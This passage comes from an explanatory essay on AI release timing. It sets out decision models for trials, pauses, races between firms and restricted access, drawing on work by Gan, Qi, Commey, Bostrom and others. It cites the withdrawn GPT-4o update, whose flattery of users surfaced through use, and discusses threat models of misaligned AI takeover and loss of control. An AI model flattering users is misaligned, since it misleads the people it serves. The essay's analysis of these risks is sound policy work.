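The example assumes that release causes the whole loss, even if the developer later withdraws the model. Suppose instead that the danger is spread evenly over the 12 months and ends if the developer withdraws the model. The developer could then release now, run the trial at the same time, and withdraw the model if the trial flagged it. This would be worth 6.47, compared with 5.97 for waiting. But if the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, so testing after release would not prevent the loss. Releasing now would again be worth only 2, and waiting would be better.

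The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the general principle in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. If an action is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its effects, its average payoff overstates its value, because acting now gives up the chance to use what they learn later.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies later work on this idea to a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. More uncertainty about future AI, with the same average outcome, makes waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of installing now. Similarly, if the model in the invented example were certain to cause a loss of 10, instead of having a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, releasing it now would still be worth 2, but there would be nothing to learn from the trial.

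Tewari also finds that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that the company bears its own losses, so the analysis does not cover a release that hurts other people.

The value of continued testing also depends on the safeguards. Suppose a developer releases a model now under safeguards, runs the trial at the same time and can still withdraw the model. The trial adds 2.52 to the value of the release if the safeguards remove half of the loss, but only 0.14 if they remove 90%. A developer therefore has little incentive to finish a trial after a release like that of Claude Opus 4.

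### Harm that people discover only through use

A laboratory trial cannot help if the harm appears only when many people use a model. In the example, waiting three months without learning anything would reduce the value of the release from 2 to −1.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) examines how fast society should adopt a new technology. If society learns about the technology's risks over time, adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology at the wrong speed.

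The economist Joshua Gans later showed that this conclusion depends on how people learn about AI's harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. This is a stronger reason to speed up when people can reverse the adoption.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update fits Gans's conditions fairly well, because the flattery became apparent within days of use and OpenAI could restore the old version. But a trial with volunteers also counts as use and puts far fewer people at risk. Gans's argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence from use could be an epidemic.

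### Danger that continues during the wait

Waiting can be dangerous too. Suppose an older, less safe model stays in use until the new one replaces it, and each month it has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100. Over the three months of the trial alone, this risk reduces the value of waiting from 5.47 to 2.47, which is barely better than releasing now. If the risk is about 1.2% a month, waiting has no advantage.

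*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for a period of rapid progress during which people could permanently lose control of AI. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. A pause avoids that danger, but keeping existing models in use is also dangerous, and this danger accumulates every month.

A short pause therefore reduces the total danger only if

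m × A > w

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of standing still. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. At the start, pausing for a month reduces later hazard by about 0.119 and adds only 0.002. By month 15.9, pausing at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is little later danger left to prevent.

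Gan based these numbers on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. In particular, the assumed productivity of safety research comes from assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The scenario is not evidence that a pause would have this effect, because the effect is one of its inputs.

If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down increase the danger. One rule, a far longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, requires researchers to use an AI model from 21 months earlier. In this case, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points because it adds time mostly near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

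A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the probability by about 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. This result depends on the assumption, which may well be false, that moving faster does not make each advance more dangerous.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a maximum delay of 12 months. No rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, a company can meet them by first putting all its computing power into safety and then catching up. This leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, but customers lose all service for 30 months, a loss equal to 13% of the service's value over five years. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether both limits can be met. The estimate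 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days does not cover the productivity of safety research.

### Rivals who release first

A developer that waits can lose customers to a rival. In the invented example, if releasing late halved the developer's monthly benefit, waiting would be worth 1.7 to it, less than releasing now. Society would lose much less than the developer, because the customers who went elsewhere would still have a product. The developer also bears only part of the loss from any disaster. Even without a rival, if it bore a tenth of that loss, releasing now would be worth 11 to it and waiting only 7.27.

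*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) includes both problems in a game between two companies. Each company's product improves with time, but the first to release gets more than half of the market. Each company wants to release just before the other, so both release earlier than would be best for society. A bigger advantage for the first company widens the gap between the actual release dates and the best one.

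Invented numbers, put into Qi's simplest formulas, show how strong this pressure could be. Suppose the gap between a product's current and best possible quality shrinks at a rate of 100% a year, and companies discount future profits at 10% a year. A company without a rival would then release its product after about 29 months. If there are two companies and the first to release gets 60% of the market, both release after about nine months. If the first gets 70%, both release in less than five months.

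A minimum quality standard can solve this problem if the regulator sets it correctly, because a company cannot gain by releasing a model that fails it. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if companies must stop improving a model once they announce it. Companies then announce earlier to keep their place in the queue, and the public gets a less finished model on the same date. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not necessarily have this effect, because researchers could keep working on the model's safety during that time.

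The preprint has not been peer-reviewed and is marked "preliminary and incomplete" on its first page. It assumes that a better model is always less harmful. This is reasonable for harm from unreliable answers but not for harm from cyberattacks, where a better model can be more dangerous.

Countries face a similar conflict. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two states race to deploy human-level AI. More time for safety research makes the AI more likely to be aligned, but each state wants to deploy first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies companies whose research creates a danger they all share, and assumes that outsiders see a company's internal progress only after a delay. That delay would make an agreement to wait harder to enforce, because a company could break it for some time before its rivals noticed.

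### Adversaries who can get a similar model elsewhere

Withholding a model does not stop an attacker who has a substitute. Suppose attackers cause all of the loss in the example, and they may soon get an equally useful model from someone else whether or not the developer waits. If the chance that they will is above about 43%, waiting is no longer worth it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how quickly well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders find substitutes for a restricted model. If attackers find them faster, the restriction gives attackers an advantage in access. Attackers are plausibly faster, since a state agency can steal a model's weights or train its own model, while a small software project usually can't.

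Even then, publishing the weights may be the wrong choice, because it also helps less capable attackers who would not have found a substitute. In a simplified version of the analysis, publishing can become better than controlled access if substitution is fast enough. If misuse by less capable attackers is severe enough, publishing is never better, however fast substitution is.

A developer can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start works only if defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

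μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

Commey's illustrative rates assume that defenders take almost five months on average and attackers take about 13 months. A nine-week head start, like the one before Fable 5, would then succeed about 33% of the time. If defenders took one month on average, the same head start would succeed about 83% of the time. With the almost five-month average, even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, so helping defenders install fixes faster may be more useful than a longer delay.

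Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the assumptions tested and are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access, for example, was 7.7% with a narrow range of assumptions and 32.3% with a wide one.

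*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies a similar analysis to Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It finds that society's outcome depends on the gap between defenders' and attackers' abilities, not on how capable the models are. Giving both sides a better model leads to more attacks without making defenders better off, partly because a fix takes time to reach every user. If defenders get the better model first, they can start distributing fixes while attackers still use the older one. This supports restricting Mythos at first, if attackers had no equally good substitute.

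### Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting does much more harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

The simplest version of the argument offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

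(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The choice looks different if safety research can reduce the danger first. In the next version, waiting is worthwhile until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year), and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the danger. The formula gives these waiting times:

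| Fall in the danger each year | Danger at which to launch | Wait if the danger starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits come between these extremes.

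Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive soon after an advanced AI system is built, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to help with their work. Before that, they can study only weaker systems. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

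The length of the pause should depend on evidence. In one version, researchers test the system each time they reduce its danger by another 20%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that testing is worthwhile only if the people in charge will act on the results.

Gan's calculations only partly support a late pause. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. Starting later is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and researchers also lose half their early knowledge as models advance. In that case, the best starting point is month 9.2, but pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 3.1 percentage points more than pausing immediately. Bostrom's advice to hurry through the early stages therefore depends on a very large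 gain in research productivity that nobody has measured.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Critics object that this leaves out most of what makes human extinction terrible, and that existing people themselves want their children and humanity to have a future.

Bostrom has replied that he does not endorse this view as a complete account of ethics, but that it is useful to work out what one part of a larger moral view implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he argues that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

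This is a fair defence of the exercise, but the answer depends largely on whom it counts. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of its current level, the best plan under Bostrom's formula is to wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19% risk. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy under that plan for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 19.6 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

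Suppose instead that only humanity's survival matters and that causes other than AI have a 0.1% chance each year of ending it. By a similar calculation, the best choice is to wait almost 38 years, until the danger from AI has fallen below 1%.

Another objection is that ordinary medical research might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years if people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years. He has also said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. That reply is reasonable, but the paper never estimates how likely a breakthrough is, even though the whole case for hurrying depends on the lives that would be lost by waiting.

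The averages also don't show who gains and who dies. By the same formula, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% 1,400 years of life would be a slight improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom also considers a version in which each extra year of life matters less, which makes longer waits more attractive. In another, he gives more weight to people who are badly off, which he thinks favours an earlier launch because the old and sick have less time to wait. Neither version includes the possibility that superintelligence leaves people alive in conditions worse than death, which some critics consider a serious risk.

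Bostrom does not claim these calculations support a particular policy. He warns that a pause could move research to less careful countries or into military programmes, or let computing power accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to use its own lead to pause, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's policy has a similar escape clause.

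### What a developer can measure

Some of the inputs to these calculations come from ordinary records or tests, but the most important ones are mostly guesses.

| Input | What a developer can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit each month | Sales and time saved by users | Effects on everyone else |
| Months before replacement | Gaps between past releases | When the next major advance will come |
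| Accuracy of the trial | False alarms on models known to be harmless | The share of dangerous models it would catch |
| Effect of safeguards | Legitimate requests blocked, and attacks that get through in tests | The share of real harm prevented |
| Value of a head start | How quickly users install fixes | When attackers will find a substitute |
| Danger of the model | Scores on tests of particular abilities | The probability and size of a disaster |

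Guesses about the chance of catastrophe vary widely. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75% with a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and with median estimates between 5% and 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would not produce a better estimate. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

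A developer that doesn't know the exact probability of danger can still use the formula to find the probability above which it should wait. Suppose a model produces $1 billion of benefit a month and could cause a loss of $300 billion, which is in the range that OpenAI calls severe harm. With the trial from the invented example, the developer should wait if it thinks the probability of danger is above about 1.7%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% would both choose the trial over an unprotected release, while someone who puts it at 1% would not.

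If the developer published its estimates and this threshold before the trial, outsiders could see which guess they disagreed with.
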